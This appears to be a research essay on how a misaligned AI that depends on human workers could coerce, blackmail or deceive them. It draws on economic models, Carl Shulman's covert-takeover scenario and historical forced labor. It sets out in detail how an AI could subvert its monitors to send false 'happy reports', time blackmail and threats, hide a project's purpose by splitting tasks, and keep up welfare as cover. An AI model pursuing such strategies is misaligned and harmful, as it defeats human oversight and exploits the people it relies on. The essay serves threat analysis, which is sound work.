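Let 1 stand for what people would produce if they kept everything. If the AI takes a share t, suppose that they produce (1 − t)^e, where e measures how strongly they cut back when they keep less. The AI receives t(1 − t)^e. Raising t a little gives it a larger share of a smaller total, and the two effects balance when 1 − t = et, so its best share is

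t = 1/(1 + e).

If e is 1, the AI's best share is half of output. People produce 0.5 of potential output and keep 0.25. If threats against anyone who slows down reduce e to 0.25, the AI's best share rises to 80%, and people produce about 0.67 and keep 0.13. Output grows by a third, but people have about half as much to live on. The AI's income rises from 0.25 to 0.53, so it would profit from the threats even if enforcing them used up a quarter of potential output.

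The AI depends entirely on people in both cases, because they make everything it receives. The cases differ only in how much less people produce when the AI takes more. People are therefore protected by their ability to produce less, and they can lack that ability even when an AI needs their work.

Threats might instead make people quicker to leave or to stop trying. If that raised e from 1 to 2, the AI's best income would fall to about 0.15, and it would have done better to leave them alone. Simple digging, which a guard can measure, probably fits the first case better than chip-making does.

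### Threats, bribes and cameras

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how an AI could come to have this sort of power over people. Shulman thinks the AI's best course might be to say nothing. If it had secretly taken over the computers meant to supervise it, people would go on building whatever it needed. It would turn to threats if it had to act sooner, perhaps because someone might catch it or a newer AI was about to replace it.

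Shulman started with threats against whole countries. A government ready to shut down its data centers might hesitate if the AI running in them could kill most of its citizens. Patel suggested that governments would rather lose most of their people than lose everything to the AI. Shulman replied that they would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be sincere, though nobody could tell. The AI could also spare those who surrendered, which would give each country a reason to give in before the others.

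A misaligned AI could also offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind in AI, in exchange for buildings and workers. They would have reason to distrust the AI, but it could hand over something useful at once and remind them that a rival might accept if they refused. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to agree, and Shulman replied, "One might hope that." An AI could also threaten individual leaders, using what it had learned by hacking. Shulman compared this with the conquest of Mexico, where most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs were locals who had sided with the Spanish and were gradually subjugated themselves afterward.

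Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted far better-armed opponents. Shulman thinks an AI would do much better than the Americans did, because it would not have to respect the same legal and ethical limits and could watch everybody. Billions of phones already have cameras and microphones, and an AI could do the work of reviewing what they record. He says people resist persuasion a good deal, and he doesn't expect any one method to be decisive, so he considers the methods in combination.

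In this account, the AI mainly needs people to stay out of its way while it builds robots. Threats can secure that more easily than they can secure good work. A frightened engineer will leave the data center alone, but she may not work out why half of this week's chips are faulty.

Surveillance could make good work easier to get. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers reward success and punish failure because they can't see effort. If the employer in the earlier example could see it, it could order effort of 0.5, the level beyond which more effort would burden the operator more than it was worth. The burden of that effort on her is 0.125. Under a threat of force of 0.1, she would do it for average pay of 0.025, and the employer's profit before the cost of force would double, from about 0.11 to 0.225. She would never be punished, but her welfare would still be −0.1.

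Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if employers could dictate effort, the amount of force they used would no longer depend on workers' outside options. Surveillance that let employers do this would therefore also remove the extra protection workers get from having somewhere else to go. How far this would work in skilled jobs is uncertain, because a camera can show that an engineer is at her desk but not whether she is thinking about her work.

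Patel also asked whether the AI's need for worldwide supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this dependence would help a little if the AI revealed itself early, because large data centers are easy to find. He thought the supply chains were mainly useful for letting governments regulate AI beforehand. He also warned that the prospect of mutual destruction might not deter an AI that cared little about losing individual copies and had the equipment to rebuild industry on its own. But an AI that still needs people lacks that equipment, so Heninger's point about suicide would apply to it.

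### Threats the AI would rather not carry out

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale if the AI imprisons an engineer for refusing to work, because it then has one fewer engineer. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) finds that when a threatener can't bind itself in advance, and carrying out the threat would leave it worse off, the victim can safely refuse to pay. This result would protect anyone whose work the AI could not replace.

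A threatener can get around this by visibly raising the risk of a disaster, such as a war, instead of promising to cause one. The model in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments* implies that a blackmailer can extract a steady stream of payments this way, even if the war would hurt both sides. An AI might similarly accept a small chance of wrecking a power grid, even if it would never do so deliberately.

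Reputation can also make threats believable when they would hurt the threatener to carry out. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models someone who makes demands of a series of people. Complying costs each of them m, and the punishment for refusing would cost them r. They suspect that the threatener might be the type that always punishes. Even if it isn't, it may punish someone who refuses, at a loss, to keep the others afraid. While its reputation is strong, it can get people to comply by paying them m − r instead of m. In an example with ten targets, where m is 3 and r is 1.3, the first few comply for 1.7. If r were larger than m, the targets would pay the threatener. The payment needed rises toward the end of the series, when few people are left to frighten.

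If an AI employed thousands of people, punishing one irreplaceable engineer could be worth the loss because it would make the AI's threats more credible to the others. The AI's copies might also share a single reputation, in which case one punishment could make all of their threats more credible. As the AI came closer to self-sufficiency, its reputation among workers would matter less to it, but so would the loss of an engineer.

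Being good at predicting people might even weaken the AI's position. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI could change extortion, reports an argument that the side that is worse at prediction can have the advantage. If the AI can tell that an engineer has decided never to give in, it has nothing to gain by threatening her. She can't predict the AI in the same way, so it can't prove its own resolve to her. This helps only people who would hold out, and the essay leaves open which side better prediction favors overall.

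### Blackmailing an engineer

Blackmail is attractive to an AI without a body because it requires only a secret and other people who would punish the victim if they knew it, whereas force requires guards.

Some governments have used blackmail on a large scale. *Kompromat* (Choy 2020), named after the Russian word for compromising material, describes a secretly recorded conversation from around 1999 in which Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, told his security chief to have tax officials remind the head of every collective farm how much material the state had on them. He wanted votes from them in the coming elections rather than money. Such a system relies on leaders tolerating crime, agencies recording it, and the state keeping the files closed as long as people obey.

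Choy argues that even a ruler with an army would bother with this, because violence works best when the public supports it. People may revolt if the state jails an innocent farm director, but they will cheer if it jails a thief. A ruler who can prove theft can therefore threaten a harsher punishment, and may prefer subjects who steal. Choy's model predicts such regimes where the state is bad at collecting taxes and either very bad or very good at detecting crime. An AI that had no legal authority over anyone but could read everyone's messages would resemble a state that is bad at collecting taxes and very good at detecting crime.

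A blackmailer can fabricate a damaging secret about an engineer who has none. In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-protection organization Thorn, about one in eight of those who had experienced sexual extortion said that someone had threatened them with a fake image made with AI (*Sexual Extortion & Young People*, 2025). But as fakes become common, people may also stop believing real evidence, which would make threats to reveal it less effective.

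### Paying a blackmailer who keeps the secret

A blackmailer who has been paid still has the secret and can demand more. When hackers stole data from the school software company PowerSchool in December 2024, the company paid them to delete it. Education Week (2025) reported that school districts later received extortion demands. North Carolina's education department, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said that PowerSchool had assured customers that the data had been destroyed, and that this had "proven to be incorrect." Thorn analyzed reports of financial sextortion and found that 27% of the victims who mentioned paying described further demands.

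An AI would be no better than a human blackmailer at proving that it had deleted every copy, but victims may pay anyway. In *Money Or Reputation*, Leppämäki (2025) models a blackmailer who cannot make a binding promise to keep quiet, and still finds an equilibrium in which the victim pays. The payment includes a premium that makes keeping quiet worth more to the blackmailer than taking the money and talking.

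Repeated demands are less of a problem for a blackmailer who wants labor, because people already work every day. Shavell and Spier also consider a threatener that would gain by carrying out its threat. If the relationship has a known end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If it has no fixed end, the victim may keep paying, and the threatener holds back because it expects the next payment. When an AI blackmails an engineer, her daily work takes the place of these payments, and the AI has a reason to keep her secret for as long as it wants her to keep working.

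This arrangement would break down if both sides knew the date robots would replace her. If the AI could gain something by exposing her, perhaps by frightening others, nothing would stop it from doing so after her last day. She would then have no reason to work that day, and by the same reasoning no reason to work the day before. But nobody knows the date, so the arrangement could last for years.

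The prospect of further demands might also discourage people from becoming engineers. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (1998) examines a similar problem, in which corrupt officials ask businesses for more once they have invested. An official can still attract new businesses by asking for less at the start, at least when the businesses have no choice of technology. An AI could similarly demand less from new recruits at first.

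### What blackmailers actually ask for

Blackmail can extract actions as well as money. Among the victims in Thorn's survey, 31% had faced a demand to meet in person, 25% a demand to stay in or return to a relationship, and 22% a demand for money. Many complied, although 43% did none of the things the survey listed. Only 17% knew of a threat being carried out. But these victims were minors, and about a third of them knew the blackmailer offline, so the results are weak evidence of how adult engineers would respond to a stranger.

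Organized criminals, who can choose what to demand, want money. *Online sextortion* (Edwards and Hollely, 2023) analyzed more than 23,000 reports that victims had sent to a support site. Over 19,000 described a financial motive, and only about 25 described a demand for sexual material or acts. The site mainly deals with fraud, so it attracts reports about money, but the gap is very large. Money is easy to count, while a blackmailer who wants a turbine repaired has to check the repair. An AI could check more easily than a gang could. It could also blackmail rich people for money and use it to hire engineers, but it would still be paying the engineers.

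Spies offer a closer comparison, because foreign governments want secret and often skilled help from people inside guarded institutions. The Federation of American Scientists (2008) summarized a Defense Department study which found that coercion by outsiders was playing a smaller role over time in why Americans spied. Two thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered, and 80% had received no payment. The study could include only known spies, so it would have missed people who reported a blackmail attempt at once. Still, if blackmail were an easy way to get sustained work from insiders, one would expect its role to grow. Divided loyalties were increasingly common among the spies, which suggests that an AI might do better to seek help from engineers who sympathized with it.

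### When victims talk

Many victims of blackmail keep quiet. About one in seven in Thorn's survey had told nobody, and the Dutch crime research institute NSCR found that only a small proportion of sextortion victims sought help. But in *What Predicts Law Enforcement Reporting Among Male Sextortion Victims?*, a study of 222 men, those who had paid were more likely to have gone to the police, as were those who had confided in someone they trusted.

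A blackmailer with one victim may accept a small risk of being reported, but that risk would become too large for an AI that had to coerce the staff of a whole chip plant. If each of 100 engineers independently had a 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be about 0.6%. The AI could improve these odds by choosing victims with more to hide, or by reading their messages and stepping in before they talked. But a report would also do more damage to the AI than to a criminal gang. A gang that loses one victim can move on to another, whereas investigators who traced a threat to an AI might shut down or retrain every copy.

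## The case that deceived people will work without sharing the gains

A misaligned AI that depends on people may not have to reward or frighten them if they don't know they are working for it. An engineer who has no idea that her work serves the AI would keep repairing the turbine and collecting her salary, much as she did last year. Unlike an engineer who is being blackmailed, she would have nothing to report to the police.

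### A takeover that looks like success

Shulman described the fullest version of this in his interview with Patel. He began by observing that people's controls over an AI are themselves software. They include the program that adjusts the AI during training, the tools for inspecting its inner workings, and any lie detector researchers might build. An AI that broke into the servers it ran on could alter all of these. It might not have to break in if people had asked it to design the next generation of AI, or the systems that generation would run on, because it could plant weaknesses there and use them later.

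People could lose control at that point without knowing it. They would keep getting "happy reports," which Shulman compared to a Potemkin village, a sham front. Companies would believe they had made their AI safe, and governments would believe it was helping them cure diseases and keep up with rival armies. The AI would do better to stay where it was than to escape to a hidden computer, because giant data centers are few and easy to find. It could avoid attention and let the owners keep supplying electricity and chips.

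People would build more for a misaligned AI the longer it could wait. Shulman thinks governments that distrust each other might rush to build robot factories and automated armies for fear of falling behind. People might notice the takeover only when one of these armies disobeyed an order.

The scenario assumes that the AIs people use to police other AIs would all like to take over, and could coordinate. Shulman states this assumption openly, and the scenario depends heavily on it, because a single honest monitor might expose the others.

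### Welfare as cover

While the AI waits, the power company pays the turbine operator's wages with money from its customers, and taxes or insurance pay for her hospital care. The AI contributes nothing to either, so living standards could stay high for years without its sharing anything. They might even rise, because an AI that poses as helpful has to provide some real help. People who ask it for a cure, for example, can see whether the patients recover.

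These would be real benefits, but the AI would provide or tolerate them only to avoid scrutiny. The need to avoid scrutiny protects different people than the need for labor does. The AI has no use for the operator's retired father, but it has a reason to leave him alone, because doctors and journalists would investigate if pensioners started dying in unusual numbers. To avoid suspicion, however, the AI only has to preserve roughly what people expect, and many people expect little, so those who were already poor can stay poor.

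How long the AI keeps treating people well depends on how much it would lose if discovered. Suppose that neglecting people would add 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of discovery, and that the AI would then lose 100 units because people would shut it down. Keeping up appearances is worth 10 units a year to it. Once it controls the army, or has copies that nobody can switch off, it might lose only 5 units if discovered, and appearances are worth half a unit a year. If maintaining them takes more than that, it stops. The calculation is the same whether or not the AI still needs turbine operators. It might need them for another ten years but force them to work, so the good treatment could end while the AI still depends on people.

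A more patient AI might stay hidden for a very long time. One reader of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, imagined an AI that did so for 50 or even 500 years. It would try to prevent large wars, climate change and power failures, so that people didn't wreck its hardware by accident. Several generations might do well under such an AI, but they couldn't know when it meant to stop.

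### From one afternoon's help to a whole industry

The post, a request for new ideas, opened with a scenario Yudkowsky had already proposed. An AI designs some proteins and emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then finds one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones, and the AI no longer needs people. A reader suggested telling the person that the mixture was a good drug.

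Yudkowsky didn't need to choose between payment, blackmail and deception, because any of them might work on one person for one afternoon. An AI that needs a chip industry for ten years has to keep thousands of skilled people at work, which is much harder. A story about a new drug won't do that, but three other kinds of deception or persuasion might.

The simplest deception is to mislead workers about who they are working for. Another reader of the post imagined an AI posing as a wealthy investor who contacts founders by email, or by phone with a synthetic voice. It would fund the projects it liked and give good advice. The founders would get to build what they had wanted to build anyway, and they would have no particular reason to insist on a meeting.

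A false principal can't ask for more than a real one could. As a skeptic in the same discussion pointed out, an AI in the role of chief executive could negotiate a merger, but it couldn't simply hire scientists and have them mass-produce nerve gas. This limit is less reassuring if the AI mostly needs people to generate electricity and make chips, because real employers ask for these things every day.

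The second method is to split the work so that no one sees what it is for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal analysis of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that hire people through online labor platforms, gives the example of a terrorist attack. A user gets around an agent's safeguards and has it plan the attack. The agent pays one person to buy fertilizer, another to buy a backpack and a third to rent storage space. Others find out where a big sporting event will take place and buy tickets. Each errand is legal, and these people would have no reason to suspect the plan.

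Criminal law calls people who are tricked into carrying out a crime innocent agents. In a case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder and did not convict her. But if the poisoner is an AI acting on its own, the law has nobody to convict, because the AI isn't a legal person and neither its user nor its developer intended the crime. Workers who suspect something and prefer not to ask may be guilty through willful ignorance. Krook would also make users and hired workers liable for commonly known risks whatever they intended, which would at least give workers a reason to ask who is hiring them.

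Chip-making is harder than a shopping list to split among people who each see only their own part, because an engineer looking for the cause of faulty wafers has to understand how the steps fit together. But she can know everything about the factory without knowing whom the chips will serve, so an AI could hide the factory's purpose from its workers more easily than it could hide how the factory works.

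The third method is sincere conversion, in which people come to share the AI's goals. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent hires people through Fiverr, a freelancing site, to set up a company and organize meetings. Within weeks it is running a pyramid scheme with a small religion to inspire the followers, who don't share the user's horror at the scheme.

Conversion has a big advantage for the AI, because converts may work for less and may stay even after learning who is behind the cause. But the people most open to a new religion may lack skills the AI needs, such as lithography, and the AI may also have to give them something in return. In another scenario from the 2014 discussion, an AI founds a country and runs it so well that people flock to join, and most of them sincerely support it when it goes on to conquer the world. At least up to that point,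 the AI has won people over by sharing its gains with them.

### Hiring people by the task

Krook points out that an agent with a credit card and a login can already hire people on ordinary freelancing sites. A newer site, RentAHuman, caters specifically to agents. In December 2026, it advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people available for work, under the slogan "Give your AI a body." The requester or their AI agent describes a task and the proof required, chooses a worker, and checks the proof before the site releases payment.

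Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on February 20, about two weeks after the site's launch. The median offer was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine listings came through software channels instead of the web page. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI acted alone. But some accounts posted successive tasks less than a minute apart, and one system asked workers to phone an organization and send the answers to an address where software would collect them. Another account wrote "I need a body" and requested a design for a robot shell.

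The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including those that used the software channels, so workers could not tell what kind of employer they were dealing with. Nobody had to invent a fake employer to mislead them. The listings still drew a median of 29 applications each.

Far less work seems to have been done. Requesters had filled only a small share of the places they advertised. One of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent in a screenshot, but never heard back or got paid. By the end of May the site still had few AI employers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 779 task listings, of which 676 had a human label and only 72 an agent or bot label. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, and two rival sites had one listing between them. Three quarters of the agent and bot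 listings were for tasks in the physical world, against 45% of the human ones, but they came from just 20 displayed names.

Many people are willing to sign up for errands without knowing who wants them done. This is weak evidence about whether chip plant workers would do the same, because they take jobs for years and know their managers.

Some people also have steadier jobs under an AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna, an AI agent that runs a San Francisco shop for the company Andon Labs, had hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months before it recommended firing a worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation before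 acting on it. One founder thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner.

These workers' security comes from Andon Labs and employment law. A misaligned AI in Luna's position could leave that security in place because someone else pays for it, so an outsider who looked only at the contracts could not tell that AI from Luna.

### What deception does to the models

Sanctions in Thompson's model can deter only thefts that people notice. Some numbers, which are not his, show what happens if they sometimes miss one. Suppose that honest trade is worth 60 to the AI, that a theft nobody notices is worth 100, and that a theft people notice and punish costs it 50. If people notice a share q of thefts, stealing is worth on average

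100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q.

The AI's expected payoff from stealing is more than 60 whenever q, the chance that people notice the theft, is below about 0.27. Governments can make up for poor detection with harsher penalties, as long as they catch some thefts. If the penalty were 300, the AI would steal only if people noticed fewer than one theft in ten.

The threat of moving to a rival AI's territory has the same weakness, because people who blame their missing zinc on bad luck or a corrupt official may not leave.

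Thompson's monopolist holds back only because people who lost everything would also lose the means or the will to produce. Deception might preserve the will, since people might work as hard as ever if they saw their savings grow on a screen while the AI secretly took the goods backing them. In the earlier example, an AI that could seize 100 units every year in this way would never settle for a tax of 60, however patient it was. It couldn't take everything, because people would soon notice if they had no food, but it could take whatever they don't expect to use soon, such as their pensions.

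Deception does the worst damage to Thompson's most hopeful result, in which people produce only for their own needs until the AI pays them in advance. They will only hold back like this if they expect the AI to rob them. Otherwise they will produce for the market as usual, and in Thompson's model an AI that gets one chance at a full warehouse always empties it, leaving people with their worst outcome instead of their best.

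Deception also changes the model of coerced labor. In that model, a worker accepts any job worth at least u, her outside option, and a threat of harm g lowers that minimum to u − g. Suppose instead that nobody threatens her, but she believes her outside option is worth b less than it really is. Perhaps the AI filters the job advertisements she sees, so she thinks the other power plants have stopped hiring. She will then accept any job worth at least u − b, so b replaces g in the wage formula, and a mistake of 0.1 has the same effect as a threat of harm of 0.1. She works harder, earns less for each success, and ends up 0.1 worse off than if she had quit, though she feels free and may even be grateful for the job.

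Refusal is a bigger problem for an AI that deceives workers than for one that threatens them. An employer that relies on threats can punish a worker who refuses, to deter the others. But if an employer keeps its workers by falsely telling them that no other plants are hiring, a worker who quits will find out the truth and can tell her old colleagues.

A lie about the purpose of the work hides a reason to refuse the job. If the operator knew that her turbines powered an AI that meant to overthrow her government, she might demand a huge wage, and many people would refuse at any wage. Hiding the purpose removes this objection and leaves everything else she considers unchanged, so she runs the turbines for the ordinary rate. The AI gains much more from this lie than from one about job advertisements, and it doesn't have to cut her pay.

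### Where the lies could fail

Lies about a chip plant would have to be consistent across the records kept by its managers, suppliers, auditors and tax inspectors. An AI that had taken over the computers could keep those records consistent better than any human conspiracy, but it couldn't edit people's memories or files on machines it didn't control. The more people who have to believe something specific and false, the more likely it is that two of them will compare what they know.

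Most workers, however, don't have to believe anything specific. The operator has never asked who uses the electricity, so the AI can just not tell her. It only has to lie to the people who supervise it. They are fewer and more suspicious, but people have fooled suspicious colleagues before. Patel gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced shrewd Southern conservatives that he was on their side. They promoted and funded him, and once he was president he did the opposite of what they expected.

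People may also come up with their own explanations for what an AI leaves unexplained. One reader in the 2014 discussion thought that if an AI secretly controlled a company like Google and the company began buying makers of military robots, outsiders would try hard to think of sensible business reasons for the purchases. The need for consistency is therefore a serious obstacle to lying about things people can see, like wages at the plant down the road, but less of an obstacle to keeping quiet about a purpose.

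Physical results are easier to verify than reports. An inspector can read an electricity meter or count the chips in a warehouse without relying on software. This should make it hard for an AI to divert much of what people produce, and harder still for it to run a secret factory. But an inspector who tests whether a robot works may learn nothing about whom it will obey next year. In Shulman's scenario, people want the robots and order them openly, so every delivery matches its invoice until the end.

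The AI has to check results too, and without hands it depends on what people send it. Of the listings that YeckehZaare collected, 37% asked for a photograph, 31% for something that identified the worker, and 19% for repeated work, availability or evidence. A photograph can show that someone replaced a bearing, but not that the bearing will last. Secrecy makes checking harder, because a worker who doesn't know what a part is for can't point out that the specification is wrong. Splitting up the work probably lowers quality the most, while a false principal lowers it less because the engineers can see everything except who is really in charge.

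The last objection is that paying people small amounts honestly may be easier than lying to them. This is clearly right for errands. If a stranger will take a photograph for $10, there is no need to invent an elaborate story to get it for free.

It is probably right for engineers as well. Suppose an AI could trick 10,000 of them into accepting $20,000 a year less than they could get elsewhere. That would save $200 million a year, most of which would go to their employers unless the AI diverted it. If the AI's hidden position were worth $1 trillion to it, the trick would be a mistake if it raised the yearly chance of discovery by more than one in 5,000. A careful AI would let the engineers earn what they could get elsewhere. It would also prefer human companies to keep paying them, since it might struggle to pay for a whole industry itself. Shulman thinks an AI could steal enough to hire people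 for particular jobs, but he doubts that tens of billions of stolen dollars would pay for a nation-scale military.

The deceived engineers would probably earn normal salaries, about what they could have earned elsewhere. But they would accept that pay only for work they believed was ordinary. If they had known what they were building, they could have demanded far more or refused to build it.

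## Whether coerced people do skilled work well

An engineer who discovers that she works for a misaligned AI may want to quit. The AI then has to offer her more or frighten her into staying. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, threats always raise effort. But skilled work also takes care and initiative. A chip technician who works fast but carelessly can ruin a batch of wafers, and a grid operator who is afraid of blame may hide a fault until it causes a blackout. If fear spoils this kind of work, even a selfish AI would have to pay people to do it well.

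### Effort and care

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, built a model that distinguishes work that mostly takes effort from work that mostly takes care. Pain gets people to work harder, and an overseer can easily see who has stopped digging. But pain also makes people anxious and angry, which may help someone swing a pick but won't help him prune a vine. So masters do best to use pain for the first kind of work, and ordinary rewards, including the hope of freedom, for the second. Fenoaltea thinks this explains how masters ran mines, workshops, farms and households in antiquity and the Americas.

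Some of his examples fit well. At Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, forced laborers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who worked the seam with picks were all free. In the Colombian Chocó, slave miners separated gold from river gravel, which takes care, and their masters freed them unusually often.

Careless or vengeful workers also do more damage when they work with more valuable property. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South in 1860 worked with about $200 worth of property that needed care, about a quarter of the price of an average slave. A slave in a Roman vineyard tended vines that had cost about five times his own price to establish. A single lithography machine for advanced chips costs well over $100 million, so by this measure a chip plant is one of the riskiest places to use workers who resent their employer.

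Fenoaltea's evidence that fear itself spoils careful work is weaker. It includes psychological research on arousal and a claim that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. Military historians now doubt that claim.

*Slavery and Information* (2013) explains the rewards by how hard the work was to observe. A master who can't tell whether a slave is working well doesn't know when to punish, so he has to reward good results instead. In both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves whose work was hard to observe had a better chance of freedom.

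If fear makes people worse at skilled work, for example by making an engineer's hands shake, an AI can't fix that by watching them. But if masters paid for careful work only because they couldn't see carelessness, an AI that can watch everyone might not have to pay for it.

### Cotton pickers and blacksmiths

Economists still disagree about how productive American slavery was. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that southern slave farms got about 35% more output than northern family farms from the same land, labor and capital. They attributed much of the difference to field hands working in gangs at a common pace. In *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976), Paul David, Richard Sutch, Gavin Wright and other critics objected, among other things, that Fogel and Engerman had measured output by its value in a year when the cotton crop was exceptionally good and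 demand was strong. Those conditions could make cotton land look efficient regardless of who worked it.

The two sides also argued about whipping. Fogel and Engerman calculated from one Louisiana planter's diary that each hand was whipped an average of 0.7 times a year, which sounds rare. Herbert Gutman used the same diary to show that someone on the plantation was whipped every four or five days, so nobody there could forget the threat.

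Cotton picking suited force because planters could weigh what each picker brought in and punish those who fell short. Between 1801 and 1862, the amount a slave picked in a day roughly quadrupled. Edward Baptist attributes this to torture, whereas Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who compiled the figures, attribute it mainly to better varieties of cotton. The pickers gained almost nothing, and Richard Steckel estimates that about half of enslaved children died before they were five. Closer monitoring would probably not have changed much, because planters already knew how much each person picked.

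But slaves also did skilled work. According to Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought*, a prime field hand sold for more than $1,200 in the mid-1850s and a skilled blacksmith for 55% more, while buyers paid up to 65% less for a slave who was disabled or unreliable. Buyers would not have paid the premium for a blacksmith if they had expected him not to use his skill.

Some owners got skilled work by offering rewards. John McDonogh, who ran a brickyard and construction business in New Orleans, let his slaves buy their freedom in installments. But he turned down $5,000 for a man he let buy his own freedom for $600, and Fenoaltea suspects he acted out of philanthropy.

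How well coercion worked may also have depended on how many slaves an owner had. *“Soft” slavery in Brazil* (Versiani, 2007) argues that coercion could get the most out of slaves in large-scale farming but was generally inefficient in small holdings, whose owners tended to prefer positive incentives. An AI could have a huge workforce and still give each worker individual attention, so it is hard to say which kind of owner it would resemble.

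### Prisoners who dug canals and prisoners who designed bombers

The Gulag, the Soviet system of labor camps, held about 2.5 million people at its peak around 1950. Most did heavy work. From 1931 to 1933, more than 100,000 prisoners dug the 227-kilometer White Sea Canal, largely with hand tools. Official records list about 12,000 deaths, and the canal was too shallow for most seagoing ships. Camps tied food to output, so a prisoner who fell behind got less to eat and fell further behind. In 1942, when food was scarce nationwide, about a quarter of all prisoners died, according to Anne Applebaum's *Gulag* (2003).

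Prisoners survived partly by faking work. Some sawed the ends off old logs to pass them off as freshly cut. Closer monitoring would have caught this and might have got the camps more timber, but more prisoners would probably have starved.

The Soviet camps also used rewards. In the 1930s they shortened the sentences of prisoners who beat their targets. Stalin complained in 1938 that this released the best workers and left the worst, and the state abolished the practice the next year. It brought back early release after the war and extended wages to most prisoners in 1950. *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev, uses the camps' archives to trace these changes. An AI would have Stalin's problem with its best engineers, because they might leave if it rewarded them with freedom.

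The secret police also ran design bureaus for imprisoned engineers. In one, Andrei Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber and Vladimir Petlyakov's team designed the Pe-2. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s. In his memoir *Stalin's Aviation Gulag*, Leonid Kerber, who worked there as a prisoner, recalls decent food and clean beds. Petlyakov went free in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941, after aircraft they had designed in prison had flown.

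These bombers are hard to reconcile with the claim that captives can't do creative work. They fit Fenoaltea's model better, because the police treated designers much more gently than diggers. A guard could not have judged a wing design by watching the engineer draw it, however closely. The designers' rewards were small, though, and looked generous mainly because everyone knew the alternative. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, had nearly died at a gold mine in Kolyma before he joined Tupolev's bureau. Many of the engineers also loved aircraft and feared Germany. An AI might have trouble finding captives who wanted its project to succeed as much as these men did.

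### Foreign workers in German arms plants

By August 1944, about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, more than a quarter of its workforce, according to Ulrich Herbert's *Hitler's Foreign Workers*. Western Europeans generally got better food and pay than Soviet workers, whom the state kept in guarded barracks, and concentration camp prisoners fared worst.

Arms makers got complicated products out of coerced foreign workers partly by splitting craftsmen's work into short, repeated steps and buying special-purpose machines. German foremen and skilled workers set up the machines and checked the results. Most of the foreigners therefore needed much less skill than making the whole product required.

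At the Mittelwerk, an underground factory, concentration camp prisoners helped assemble more than 5,000 V-2 rockets, among the most complicated weapons of the war. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camp system, which supplied the factory, and about a third of them died. The SS hanged prisoners it suspected of sabotage. Many rockets failed, but the design was new and production was rushed, so it is hard to know how much sabotage and exhaustion contributed. More inspectors would have caught more bad welds without making starving prisoners weld any better.

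Even the SS began rewarding hard-working prisoners in 1943, offering them cigarettes, extra letters and canteen vouchers. Some German employers cut the rations of Soviet workers who fell short and gave the food to those who did better.

### Whom rebels force and whom they reward

In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, Beber and Blattman (2013) ask why some rebel groups abduct recruits while others reward them. Their model resembles Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, but the rebel leader operates without a state's support and can do little to people who escape.

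An adult recruit's effort, a, is again the chance of success, and it costs him a². He gets G after a success and B after a failure, where a negative number means a punishment. As before, the gap between the two outcomes sets his effort, so G − B = 2a. His expected welfare is

aG + (1 − a)B − a².

Replacing G with B + 2a reduces this to B + a². He stays only if that is worth at least u, his outside option, so the leader needs

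B ≥ u − a².

If the recruit's effort is 0.5, a² is 0.25. When he has nothing to go back to, the leader can punish failure by up to 0.25. If life outside is worth 0.2 to him, the punishment can't exceed 0.05. If it is worth 0.3, the leader has to give him something even when the raid fails.

Able people usually know they have better options elsewhere. Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, concludes that if punishing recruits takes as much of a leader's resources as rewarding them, he will always choose to reward able recruits over coercing less able ones. Coercing the less able makes sense only when punishment takes relatively few resources, for example because the group has no supporters whom its cruelty would drive away. Leaders choose children, who are generally worse fighters, if the children are easier to indoctrinate or have less to go back to, or only believe they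 do.

The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, which abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 people, fits this account. Only 5% of the former abductees whom Beber and Blattman asked had ever received a material reward, usually extra food, while 54% had suffered severe beatings. The group raided and looted but never overthrew the government. About 82% of abductees eventually escaped. People abducted at ages 24 to 26 stayed for an average of four and a half months, compared with about a year for those abducted at 11 to 13. Commanders gave older recruits guns sooner but worried that they would run away. Older recruits also received more propaganda and promises, with 79% of the oldest group reporting them, compared with 42% of the children.

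The group's leader, Joseph Kony, banned radios so that his fighters would not hear that the government had offered them amnesty. Most escapes happened at night or while recruits were out scavenging, so closer watching would have prevented some of them, but it would not have made frightened children good soldiers.

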